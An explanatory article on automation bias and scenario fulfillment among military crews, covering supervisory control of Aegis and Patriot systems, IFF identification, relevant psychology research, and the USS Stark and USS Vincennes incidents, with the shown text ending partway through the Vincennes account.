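# Automation bias and scenario fulfillment in military incidents

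## Background: how people supervise automated weapons and warning systems

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, instead of checking other evidence. Scenario fulfillment is the unconscious distortion of incoming data to fit a situation people already believe they are in. Investigators and psychologists use both ideas to explain why trained military crews have fired on the wrong aircraft or failed to stop an attacker. The cases they cite most are USS Stark, an American frigate that an Iraqi jet hit with missiles in 1987; USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988; and the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. By contrast, a Soviet officer in 1983 correctly judged that a missile alarm was false.

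The people in these incidents all worked with machines that did much of the detecting and tracking. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person monitors, directs and can interrupt a machine that does the task itself. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) traces how it came to air defense. Anti-aircraft gunners once found their targets by eye and ear and fired as many shells as they could. Long-range bombers and expensive missiles ended that practice from the 1950s on. Commanders had to pick one unit to fire one missile, or at most two, at each intruder, and computers began to recommend which unit should fire at which intruder. Patriot, which the US Army fielded in the early 1980s, built some of that logic into the weapon itself.

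Supervising an automated weapon takes its own skills, and firing is a very small part of the job. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) define supervision in air defense as the ability to understand how the mission, the machine's settings and one's own role fit together, set the machine up accordingly, read its data correctly, respond, and adapt when conditions change.

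### The engagement sequence

A US Navy training text, *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, takes the trainee through a fictional attack at two in the morning. The trainee plays the tactical action officer, who controls the ship's weapons when the captain is absent, on a cruiser about 300 nautical miles off the coast of a hostile "Nation Q". The first sign is an alarm from a receiver that detects signals from other radars. The receiver compares the signal with a stored library and shows its direction but not the distance to its source. Moments later, the long-range search radar picks up a faint return, which gives the distance.

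At about this point the software opens a track, the combat system's record of one detected object, with a number, position, speed and altitude. The crew then refers to the object by its track. In the Navy's scenario the receiver next matches the emission to an attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles, and a second radar adds height. When the aircraft's radar switches from searching to following a single target, the officer infers that a launch is near. The rules of engagement, the standing orders on when a crew may use force, now permit self-defense. The officer selects a missile, the computer calculates where missile and aircraft will meet, the officer authorizes release, and the ship guides the missile in. A companion page, *The Fire Control Problem*, generalizes this sequence to every weapon system, which has to detect, locate, classify and track a target, then select a weapon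 and neutralize the target.

The scenario is easy for the trainee because all the evidence points the same way. When an aircraft keeps its radar off, the crew has only its position, height and speed, and whatever its radio transponder sends. Most such aircraft are harmless. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the air traffic center in Oman in one week of July 1988. The base rate is the share of real threats among all the objects or alerts that operators face, and for most crews on most days it is close to zero.

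### Identification friend or foe

Crews rely on identification friend or foe (IFF) to distinguish harmless aircraft from hostile ones. The ship or battery sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. The codes are grouped into modes. Modes 1 and 2 are military. Military and civil aircraft both use Mode 3, in which air traffic controllers assign a four-digit number that the pilot enters, so that they can tell flights apart. Mode C reports altitude. Mode 4 was the encrypted military mode at the time of the naval incidents.

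A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend, since an enemy should not have the key. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because the transponder or the equipment that sends the query may be off or broken. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 Navy manual that warned sailors of this fault but still told them to assume an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came.

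A civil code proves only that somebody has set a transponder to answer in Mode 3. Military aircraft also carry Mode 3, because they share the sky with airliners, so the code does not prove that an aircraft is civilian. U.S. Department of Defense investigators recorded that Iranian military aircraft had replied in Modes 1, 2 and 3 and had at times followed commercial air routes. In his endorsement of their findings, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff pointed out that an attacker could use Mode 3, or no mode at all, as camouflage.

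That argument is sound but easy to overstate. Airliners reply in Mode 3 nearly all the time and attacking aircraft only some of the time, so a Mode 3 reply is still evidence that an aircraft is civilian. The evidence is stronger if the aircraft is also climbing steadily along an airway. A military code can also mislead if it comes from a different aircraft than the one the operator is trying to identify.

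### Where the work happens

A warship's crew supervises these systems from the combat information center, where it combines sensor data and decides on engagements. On a cruiser in 1988, according to the *Vincennes* inquiry, the captain and the tactical action officer sat there with an officer responsible for the air battle and specialists who each handled one task, such as identification or monitoring electronic emissions. Only the captain and the tactical action officer could release weapons.

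The ship's combat system was Aegis, a radar and computer suite that can follow many tracks at once and share them with other ships. The crew could load it with standing rules. One rule sent IFF queries to tracks every minute. Another labeled an unevaluated track "assumed enemy" if it flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, and others raised an alert when an inbound aircraft came within set distances. Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was following, and the chairman wrote that nobody had ever advertised that it could. People made that judgment and shared it by voice over headsets.

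A Patriot battery's crew works in the engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a truck. The radar searches for, detects, classifies, identifies and tracks targets. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a field manual chapter, describes three labels for a target (unknown, friendly or hostile) and a control computer that sends the launch command once the target is labeled hostile. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes the crew's roles. A tactical control officer, usually a lieutenant or warrant officer, typically makes the firing decision and is responsible for protecting friendly aircraft in the sector. A tactical control assistant brings the launchers to readiness and presses the "engage" switch. This assistant should be a sergeant, but the researchers found specialists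 in the role and, in one unit, a private. A communications operator handles reports and keeps the log.

A battalion-level station coordinates several Patriot batteries. In White's *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*, a Patriot officer says that higher echelons tell the crew what is or is not a threat.

Aegis and Patriot can each run at several settings, which Kahn and colleagues lay side by side:

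| Setting | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Detects and tracks | Label each track from its position, speed, IFF reply and emissions |
| Automatic identification | Labels tracks by preset rules | Supervise the labels and decide on engagements |
| Semi-automatic engagement ("Auto SM" on Aegis) | Picks out threatening tracks and notifies the crew | Order each engagement |
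| Automatic engagement ("Auto-Special" on Aegis) | Fires on tracks that meet preset criteria | Halt an engagement that should not go ahead |

In semi-automatic engagement, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves, which is called management by consent. In automatic engagement, the machine acts unless the operator stops it in time, which is called management by exception. These are steps five and six on the ten-step scale of automation that Hawley and colleagues take from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. If a distracted crew does nothing, a semi-automatic system doesn't fire, which is a disaster if the threat is real, while an automatic system fires at any target that meets its criteria, including a friendly aircraft that the software has misclassified. Soldiers call a mistaken attack on their own or allied forces fratricide.

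The third workplace is a missile-warning post, which has no weapons. Its crews watch data from satellites that detect the infrared flare of a rocket launch. C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021) reports that no siren or flashing light went off in Colorado when Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in January 2020. The sensors registered the flares much as they would a space launch, and operators could see what class of missile it was and where it was heading. Such crews pass their data to air defense batteries, according to the BBC's *'Sparring in space'*. In a nuclear alert, they pass it to national leaders.

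People here mostly have to judge whether the attack is real. Podvig (1994) explains the standard safeguard: satellites and ground radars work on different physical principles, so a warning that appears on both is unlikely to come from a fault in either. The Soviet Union never completed its radar network and had to rely more on its satellites. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) recounts one American false alarm, in which someone loaded a training tape of a massive Soviet strike into a computer at the Cheyenne Mountain control center. Missile crews prepared to launch. Leaders found the error when they looked at the raw satellite data, as standard procedure required.

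### The time budget

How much checking a crew can do depends on arithmetic. An aircraft at 360 knots covers 360 nautical miles in an hour, or 6 a minute. Suppose the radar first sees it at 45 miles, flying straight in, and the ship must fire by the time it is 10 miles away. The crew has

(45 − 10) ÷ 6 ≈ 5.8 minutes,

or about 5 minutes 50 seconds. The 10-mile limit reflects two needs, room for a second shot if the first misses and distance from the attacker's own weapons.

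The crew has only part of that time to think. The National Academies' *C4ISR for Future Naval Strike Groups* (2006) includes passing information around and deciding in the cycle, along with detecting and identifying. Suppose 30 seconds pass before anyone takes an interest in the new track, radio warnings and waiting for an answer take a minute, and looking up the flight schedule and asking a second ship take another minute. That leaves 3 minutes 20 seconds. At 600 knots, the crew has three and a half minutes in total, and the same delays leave one minute.

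These figures are realistic. *Vincennes* first detected the airliner at 47 miles, and the chairman estimated that the captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of it. Ballistic missiles leave far less time. A Patriot officer told White that a crew may have as little as 30 seconds to decide.

A better radar gives people more time by detecting aircraft farther away, though it doesn't help against an aircraft that takes off from a runway 50 miles away. Automation saves time between detection and the final decision by doing some of the steps faster, but it also means that people have done fewer of those steps themselves when they have to approve or refuse.

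### Terms for what goes wrong

Automation bias is a matter of degree. If a program's "hostile" labels have been right four times in five, an officer who treats one as certain without looking at anything else is showing automation bias, even if that label is correct.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a radar operator watches a track close on the ship for two minutes but reports nothing because the warning tone has not sounded. An error of commission is acting on a wrong machine output despite contradictory evidence. For example, a battery's computer labels a track as an incoming missile, and the crew fires even though headquarters has just announced that friendly jets are returning through that sector and the track is moving at a jet's speed along their route.

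Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. People reject or discount machine advice they should have followed. For example, an operator who saw the software mistake a flock of birds for a drone last week might dismiss its correct warning of a drone today.

Scenario fulfillment can occur even when the machine is right. For example, a patrol boat's crew might expect a night attack by small craft. The display shows a boat moving away at 8 knots, but the operator, certain that an attack is coming, reports it as closing. The term came into use in this field through the *Vincennes* investigation. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, quoted it in his endorsement only as a concept that could apply to one operator's reports.

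The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. Telling crews to be more skeptical of the display should help against automation bias, but it would not have helped in the patrol boat case, where the display was right. Kahn and colleagues describe the *Vincennes* case as harm from a bias against automation, which seems a stretch, because a person can misread a correct display without distrusting it. Ideally, a crew would have calibrated trust, meaning it would rely on a machine as much as the machine's reliability in the current conditions warrants. This is hard to achieve in a first battle.

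### Kinds of evidence

Official investigations can draw on recordings from the machines. From the *Vincennes* tapes, Navy analysts recovered the second-by-second movement of each track and many of the operators' button presses. They could not recover the console actions of the captain and his two senior officers, so the record is least complete around the decision itself. Investigators also know the outcome, so they are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was. A single accident also doesn't show how often crews in the same position decide correctly.

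Testimony is the main source for what a person believed at the time, but it depends on memory, which can be wrong. The *Vincennes* witnesses' recollections differed from the tapes, and the investigating admiral called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why.

Interviews and surveys reach people who do the job and have not had an accident. When Drzymala and colleagues asked Patriot soldiers to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, automation bias came seventh. Warrant officers, who had more technical expertise, seemed more worried about it, but with only 29 interviewees, the groups were too small to compare statistically. The low ranking may mean that the bias is a minor problem, or that people do not notice it in themselves.

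Experiments can show cause and effect because researchers randomly assign who gets the faulty advice. But they are not fully realistic, since volunteers at a desktop simulator know that nobody will die. Survey experiments give soldiers or cadets written scenarios and randomly vary one detail. They can reach many more people, but they measure only what respondents say they would do.

Decision-support systems are software that presents information or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Much of the public evidence about the newest ones comes from journalism. Reporters can describe practices that armed forces keep secret, but they often rely on unnamed sources and seldom learn how many recommendations people reviewed, how many they rejected and how many were wrong.

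## Theory: how attention, trust and expectation lead operators astray

Psychologists have explained these errors in two ways. One line of research studies how closely operators watch the machine, how much practice they keep and how much they trust it. The other studies what people already believe is happening, and it began with experiments on perception that involved no automation. Accounts of military incidents often treat the two explanations as one, although they predict different mistakes.

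### Monitoring and lost practice

People are bad at watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. The usual solution is an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken, and people tend not to watch a device closely when it has worked for months. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

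Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants. Her best-known argument is that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators an arbitrary collection of the rest. Operators must also take over when the machine fails, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. But manual skill and the ability to recall knowledge quickly both fade without use, so an expert who has spent a few years monitoring a machine may perform like a novice.

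She also noticed that operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. This gave them predictions and decisions about the process that a person who takes over suddenly does not have. In air defense, the equivalent would be knowing which tracks have been on the screen for an hour and where each one is going. An officer who knows this may see at once that a new "hostile" label makes no sense, while one who looks up only when an alarm sounds has little besides the label to judge by.

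Checking the machine's decisions is even harder. The computer is used because it weighs more variables than a person can, and does it faster, so the operator cannot verify its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She argued that if people must check the details, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. That loss of efficiency is a serious drawback for a crew with only five minutes.

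Her paper argues from other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own, but it has held up well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies remained. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, go further and apply the idea to the standard remedies of training, procedures and design, which can also increase the problem they are supposed to reduce. Bainbridge's argument may apply even more strongly to missile crews than to plant operators. She worried that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A Patriot crew has never done the job by hand, and in peacetime it never sees a real attack.

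### Trust and reliance

Boredom and lost skill explain why an operator might check badly, but not why one operator accepts a machine's output and another switches the machine off. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) gave the field its terms for these behaviours. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms commonly cause it. The paper also describes abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how people will perform afterwards, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. This is close to Bainbridge's complaint, and it places part of the responsibility on people who were not at the console.

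*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of operators relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behavior, so an officer can distrust a system and still rely on it because there is no time to do anything else. For an investigator, evidence that a crew followed the machine is therefore not enough to show that the crew trusted it.

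Besides calibration, Lee and See describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in reliability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust reflects the particular function in use and the conditions at that moment, or only the system as a whole over the long run.

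Specificity probably matters most for weapons, as a made-up example shows. Suppose software labels tracks correctly 98% of the time over open water and 60% of the time near a coast, and nine tracks in ten are over open water. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% ≈ 94%.

An officer who gives every label a 94% chance of being correct is relying on the labels' average accuracy. Near the coast, two in five labels are wrong, but the officer still expects errors in only about one in 17.

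Lee and See also identify three bases for trust: the machine's record of performance, an understanding of the process by which it works, and knowledge of the purpose its designers intended. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. Crews who have never fought can judge performance only from exercises. If they don't know the classification rules either, they have to rely on what the designers or their superiors have told them.

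Lee and See report one result that counts against picking suspicious people for these military jobs. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) gave people a questionnaire on their tendency toward complacency, then had them monitor automation whose reliability stayed constant. Those with high complacency scores caught 53.4% of the failures, while those with low scores caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

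### Attention or misplaced authority

Researchers disagree about how much of automation bias is a matter of trust. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and explained the results mainly in terms of attention. Complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated task, appears when people also have manual tasks that compete for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias, until then usually treated as a flaw in decision-making, depends on similar attentional processes. Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, and practice or instructions alone do not remove them.

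*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, the operator follows the machine without consulting easily available contrary evidence, apparently to save effort. In the strong form, the operator knows of the contrary evidence but follows the machine anyway, apparently out of deference to a supposed authority.

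Two older results, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss in a footnote, suggest when each form should dominate. Linda Skitka and her coauthors found that when all the relevant data were easy to see, believing that computers are superior strongly predicted who would comply with wrong advice. When the data took work to obtain, that belief mattered much less, and attention and effort mattered more. The weak form therefore seems the more likely explanation on a crowded console where the decisive reading is two menus away.

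Jovchevski and colleagues would exclude errors that people make under an unreasonable workload, because they had no fair chance to check. This exclusion is sensible for assigning blame but awkward for explaining causes, since heavy workload is one of the conditions under which Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency. It would also remove many of the military cases by definition.

The newest large review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), mostly supports earlier findings. It covers 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. Trust and task complexity were again the main drivers of automation bias, and people accepted more wrong advice when it was hard to verify. Professional experience was the best protection, but it did not eliminate the bias.

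Other findings in the review revise earlier beliefs. Confidence in one's own judgment, which an earlier review had listed as protective, did not reliably protect people. Stressing that operators were responsible for the outcome did not make them check more. Explanations of the AI's reasoning often increased trust without helping people spot its mistakes, apparently because people took an explanation as a sign of quality. Adding explanations to a targeting system may therefore make operators trust it more without helping them catch its errors.

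The evidence is less broad than it looks because 11 of the 35 studies come from healthcare, more than from any other field, and 9,000 of the participants come from a single experiment by Horowitz and Kahn on identifying aircraft.

### Expectation

None of this explains why a person would look at a correct reading and report something else. For that, psychologists usually cite a playing-card experiment from *On the Perception of Incongruity* (Bruner and Postman, 1949). Bruner and Postman showed people cards for a fraction of a second at a time, lengthening the exposure until they named the card correctly twice in a row. Some were trick cards in the wrong color, such as a black four of hearts. People needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognize a normal card and 114 milliseconds for a trick card. Many mistook a trick card for an ordinary one, seeing the black four of hearts as red, for instance,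 and some saw a compromise color such as purple. People who had already encountered one trick card recognized later ones sooner.

Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist recognizing what they do not expect, but this interpretation is less secure than the experiment's fame suggests. FORRT's replication catalog entry, *On the Perception of Incongruity*, lists one repeat of the study, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome. Horner and Tung wrote that their findings were inconsistent with resistance to incongruity. People may instead take longer to name an unfamiliar object. Viewing a flashed card is also very different from reading a radar display, which an operator can look at again.

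Expectation also affects what people look for. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that support an existing belief. In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle to test it, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most turn a card that could agree with the rule and leave one that could break it. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* notes that the puzzle has become contentious in cognitive science, and that researchers still study it because people's performance changes strikingly with its subject matter. The military concern does not depend on the puzzle, however. A crew that suspects an attack will tend to ask whether the aircraft is getting closer. The answer hardly helps, because an airliner on approach is also getting closer. Asking about the flight schedule would tell them more.

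In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein explains why skill doesn't prevent these errors. He interviewed fire commanders about past fires and reports that experienced commanders seldom compared options. They recognized a situation as a familiar type, which told them what to expect and what to do, and they tested the plan by imagining how it would play out. This is fast and usually works. It can fail when a detail doesn't fit, because an expert can nearly always think of a reason for one odd detail. If a pilot hasn't answered the radio, perhaps the pilot is hostile; if the aircraft is flying too slowly for an attack, perhaps it is saving fuel. Each explanation is plausible, but the expert never considers them together. Klein relied largely on people's recollections, which are better evidence of how experts describe their thinking than of how often it fails.

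At the far end of this range is scenario fulfillment, in which expectation alters the reading itself.

### Telling the two apart

Having expectations is not an error, and Bayes' rule helps show where each bias enters. Suppose a crew thinks an unknown boat is as likely to be hostile as harmless, so the odds are 1 to 1. Each new piece of evidence should multiply those odds by how many times as likely a hostile boat is to produce it as a harmless one.

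Suppose the software labels a boat hostile, and it gives that label to hostile boats three times as often as to harmless ones. The odds that the boat is hostile should rise from even to 3 to 1. A crew with automation bias reads the label correctly but treats it as near proof, putting the odds at, say, 100 to 1.

Now say there is no label, and the display shows the boat moving away, which harmless boats do five times as often as hostile ones. The odds that it is hostile should fall to 1 to 5. But an operator who is certain of an attack misreads the display and thinks the boat is closing. If hostile boats close five times as often as harmless ones, the operator's odds rise to 5 to 1. The operator has counted the expectation twice, properly in the starting odds and again in misreading the display.

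Automation bias leads operators to give too much weight to the machine. In scenario fulfillment, a crew relies too much on its story about what is happening, so its response to the machine depends on whether the output fits that story. If it doesn't fit, the crew may ignore the machine altogether.

| | Machine is right | Machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Crew accepts the output and acts correctly, without checking | Crew acts on the wrong output, or waits for an alert that never comes |
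| Scenario fulfillment, output fits the story | Crew accepts the output and acts correctly | Crew accepts the wrong output, much as in automation bias |
| Scenario fulfillment, output contradicts the story | Crew misreads the output or explains it away | Crew disregards the wrong output and may be right by luck |

Inquiries follow disasters, so they seldom see the cells in which a biased crew happened to do the right thing.

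The clearest way to tell automation bias from scenario fulfillment is to compare a recording of what the display showed with a time-stamped recording of what the operators said. If their reports match a wrong display, automation bias is a possible explanation. Scenario fulfillment is the better explanation if the display was correct and their reports repeatedly differed from it in the direction of what they feared, because ordinary slips should occur in both directions.

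A wrong output that also fits what the crew already believed is much harder to classify. Investigators would need intelligence messages, logs or headset conversations to show what the crew believed before the output appeared, and console records to show whether anyone looked at other data. The two biases can also occur in sequence, when a false label gives the crew a story that they then defend. Romeo and Conti describe studies in which people who saw a wrong AI suggestion before forming their own view went on to look for evidence that supported it.

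Laboratory studies have not fully separated automation bias from scenario fulfillment either. In one of the studies that Romeo and Conti cover, Selten and colleagues (2023) gave 124 police officers recommendations that agreed or disagreed with the officers' professional judgment. They found no automation bias; officers followed the advice that matched what they already thought. Romeo and Conti reply that such results do not account for people who follow wrong advice despite their reluctance. Both patterns probably occur. But the most common measure in the 35 studies is agreement with a wrong recommendation, which cannot distinguish the two patterns unless researchers also know what the person would have decided alone. Experimenters can tell them apart by varying the briefing and the machine's output separately. Investigators of a real engagement have only one briefing and one output, and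 their witnesses already know how it ended.

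## Naval investigations: USS Stark in 1987 and USS Vincennes in 1988

The two incidents happened in the Persian Gulf less than 14 months apart. Iran and Iraq were at war and were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf, Iraq to cut Iran's oil income and Iran in retaliation. In 1987, officers on *Stark* tracked an Iraqi fighter on radar but did almost nothing before its missiles hit the ship. In 1988, officers on *Vincennes* shot down an airliner they mistook for an Iranian fighter. Both crews had largely accurate data about the aircraft.

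### What Stark's crew knew

Two Exocet missiles from an Iraqi Mirage F-1 hit *Stark* at about 9:09 p.m. on 17 May 1987 and killed 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's inquiry. The version of his report that the U.S. Navy (2018) released omits his opinions, but its findings of fact follow the crew almost minute by minute. Congressional staff spent about three days in Bahrain on a separate inquiry, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Report on the staff investigation into the Iraqi attack* (1987). The U.S. Naval Institute considers Sharp's inquiry more authoritative because he cross-examined everyone involved, while the congressional staff interviewed only enlisted sailors. *Stark*'s captain and three other officers had declined, on their lawyers' advice, to give the staff a statement.

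Navy briefers had told the Stark's officers that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. On 16 May the captain, Glenn Brindel, attended a briefing on Iraq's recent "ship attack profiles", the flight patterns of Iraqi pilots hunting for ships. Iraqi aircraft flew two more of these profiles on the morning of 17 May. That evening an American radar plane tracked the Mirage, and another warship, USS *Coontz*, relayed the jet's position every three to five minutes. At about 8:15 Brindel told the tactical action officer to watch the jet closely.

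*Stark*'s radar operator found the Mirage fighter at about 9:01, eight minutes before the first hit. A minute later he told the tactical action officer that it would pass within four miles. According to Sharp's summary, however, the watch assumed it would come no closer than 11 miles. At 9:03, when the plane was 43 miles away, the operator asked permission to send a standard radio warning, and the officer answered, "No, wait". At 9:05 the pilot turned toward the ship from about 32 miles, but nobody in the combat information center noticed. He was already close enough to fire an Exocet, which has a nominal range of 38 miles.

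The Iraqi pilot launched the first missile at about 9:07. In the same minute, the tactical action officer saw the aircraft's turn on radar and had another officer call Captain Brindel's cabin, but Brindel did not answer. The ship's second-in-command had come in on routine business a few minutes earlier and was sitting at the weapons control console, so the officer who needed it had to ask him to get up. The ship sent its first radio warning to the aircraft at about 9:08, after the first launch. A lookout had seen a bright light on the horizon, which the watch first took for a ship. When the lookout realized it was a missile, he shouted a warning that reached the bridge and a sailor in the combat information center but not the tactical action officer.

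Most of the ship's defenses were working, but the crew used none of them in time:

| Defense | State during the attack |
|---|---|
| Close-in gun, a last defense against missiles | On standby throughout; its operator had left for the toilet at about 8:50 |
| Chaff launchers, which throw up decoy clouds | A sailor armed them seconds before the first hit; nobody fired them |
| Main fire-control radar | Searching; an operator locked it on the aircraft only at about 9:09 |
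| Second fire-control radar | On standby |
| Anti-aircraft missiles and 76 mm gun | Nobody assigned them to the target |
| Automatic detection and tracking for the search radar | Out of order |

The crew had not fired the close-in gun, even for practice, since 22 March, partly because they wrongly believed they could fire it only in an approved gunnery area. The tactical action officer and Brindel disagreed about which state of readiness the ship was in.

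Later accounts often say that an operator had switched off the radar warning receiver's audible alarm because it sounded too often. Sharp's released findings neither confirm this nor rule it out. An officer started to radio headquarters that *Stark* had been "locked-on to twice", so somebody knew that the fighter's radar had locked on to the ship, whether or not an alarm had sounded.

### Whether "error of omission" fits

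An error of omission, meaning a failure to act because no alert came, describes only part of what happened. The automatic tracker was broken, and the alarm may have been off. If both had been working, the tactical action officer might have noticed the aircraft's turn at 9:05 instead of two minutes later. But nothing in the findings suggests that anyone was waiting for an alert. The crew had a radar track, an estimate of how close the aircraft would come, and regular position reports from another ship, which called the flight a ship attack profile.

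The crew did not believe that the pilot would fire at them. Sharp found that the tactical action officer gave the possibility little or no credence, and that the watch organized itself to collect data for the routine report that ships filed after warning an aircraft. In Bayesian terms, the crew started with very low odds of an attack and hardly changed them as the evidence came in. This isn't scenario fulfillment either, at least in the strict sense, because nobody is on record as reporting something that the display contradicted. The crew read the display correctly when they looked at it, but misjudged what it meant.

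The Stark's crew reasonably thought an attack was unlikely, since Iraqi pilots had flown the same pattern several times that week without firing on an American ship. Low odds of an attack are a good reason not to shoot, but sending a warning, calling the captain or taking the close-in gun off standby would have had almost no downside.

The Iraqi pilot also seems to have had a scenario in mind. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), a joint American and Iraqi inquiry reported that he felt sure his target was inside Iran's declared exclusion zone and was therefore Iranian or helping Iran. The Americans placed *Stark* 10 to 15 miles outside the zone, but the Iraqis insisted it was inside.

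The Navy reprimanded Brindel and the tactical action officer, and both were to leave the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. Officers who went to the Gulf the next year would have known that the two men had been punished for waiting too long.

### How Stark shaped the rules of 1988

The rules in force in May 1987 already allowed *Stark*'s crew to defend themselves, and included guidance to captains that the Navy did not "want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack". After the attack on *Stark*, the rules changed largely in emphasis. According to Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, commanders received revised rules stressing that they did not have to be shot at before responding and had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships.

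In September 1987 the Joint Chiefs also reissued a notice that asked everyone flying over the Gulf to monitor the distress frequencies and warned that an aircraft that failed to identify itself could be at risk. Silence now counted more heavily against an aircraft, although an airliner's crew might have innocent reasons for not responding. By the summer of 1988, the American task force in the Gulf had told its ships to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

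Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the *Vincennes* inquiry for the U.S. Department of Defense, listed the *Stark* incident among 16 considerations behind the captain's decision to fire.

Crews also learned from the aircraft they met. Fogarty's team obtained figures showing that the task force's ships issued 150 radio challenges between 2 June and 2 July 1988. Of these, 125 (83%) went to Iranian military aircraft and only two (1.3%) to airliners. Seven went to Iranian F-14 fighters, all after mid-June, when F-14s began operating from the airfield at Bandar Abbas, on Iran's southern coast.

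Airliners were common over the Gulf but rare among challenged aircraft, because ships mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious. A sailor who had spent a month on these radio challenges would reasonably expect the next challenged aircraft to be military. That expectation would mislead him if an airliner took off from a shared civil and military airfield and flew straight toward his ship during a gunfight, because the ship would then challenge almost any approaching aircraft.

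The figures also don't measure intent. Iranian military aircraft were usually on patrol, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship was in February. Crews could learn from their challenges that a suspicious aircraft was probably military, but they had much less reason to think it was about to attack.

### Seven minutes on Vincennes

At 10:13 local time on 3 July 1988, *Vincennes* and the frigate USS *Montgomery* opened fire on Iranian gunboats that had shot at *Vincennes*'s helicopter. At 10:17, during the fight, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 with about 290 people aboard, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. It flew toward the ships on a regular route, inside its assigned airway.

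An operator marked the track "unknown assumed enemy" when it crossed the coast, as the task force's orders required. The label was based on where the aircraft had come from, but it read like a judgment about the aircraft itself.

The identification supervisor on the Vincennes checked the airline schedule at his console to see whether the aircraft could be a commercial flight. This was the right check, but the result was misleading. The schedule had Flight 655 leaving at 9:50, and it had left 27 minutes late, so no departure matched.

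The supervisor also had a separate indicator that showed raw IFF transponder replies from a distance he set, called the range gate. The gate did not follow a moving aircraft. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds without moving the gate. At around 300 knots, the airliner flew about seven miles in that time, while the indicator was still set to receive replies from near the airfield.

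He then saw a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with the code 1100. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used this code. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, though nobody could verify its source. A signal from there could have reached the ship because atmospheric conditions that morning were carrying radar and IFF signals unusually far along the surface. The ship's main system, which matched each reply to a track, recorded only the airliner's civil-and-military Mode 3 code, 6760.

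At about 10:20 the supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screens that the captain and his senior officers used. Several men believed they had already heard "F-14" from the ship's signals intelligence room, though the man on duty there denied reporting it. Fogarty thought the room probably had raised the first alert. If so, the supervisor may have been looking for a fighter when he saw the Mode 2 reply.

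One officer objected at about 10:21, when he saw the aircraft climbing slowly at 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He stood up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was possibly a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

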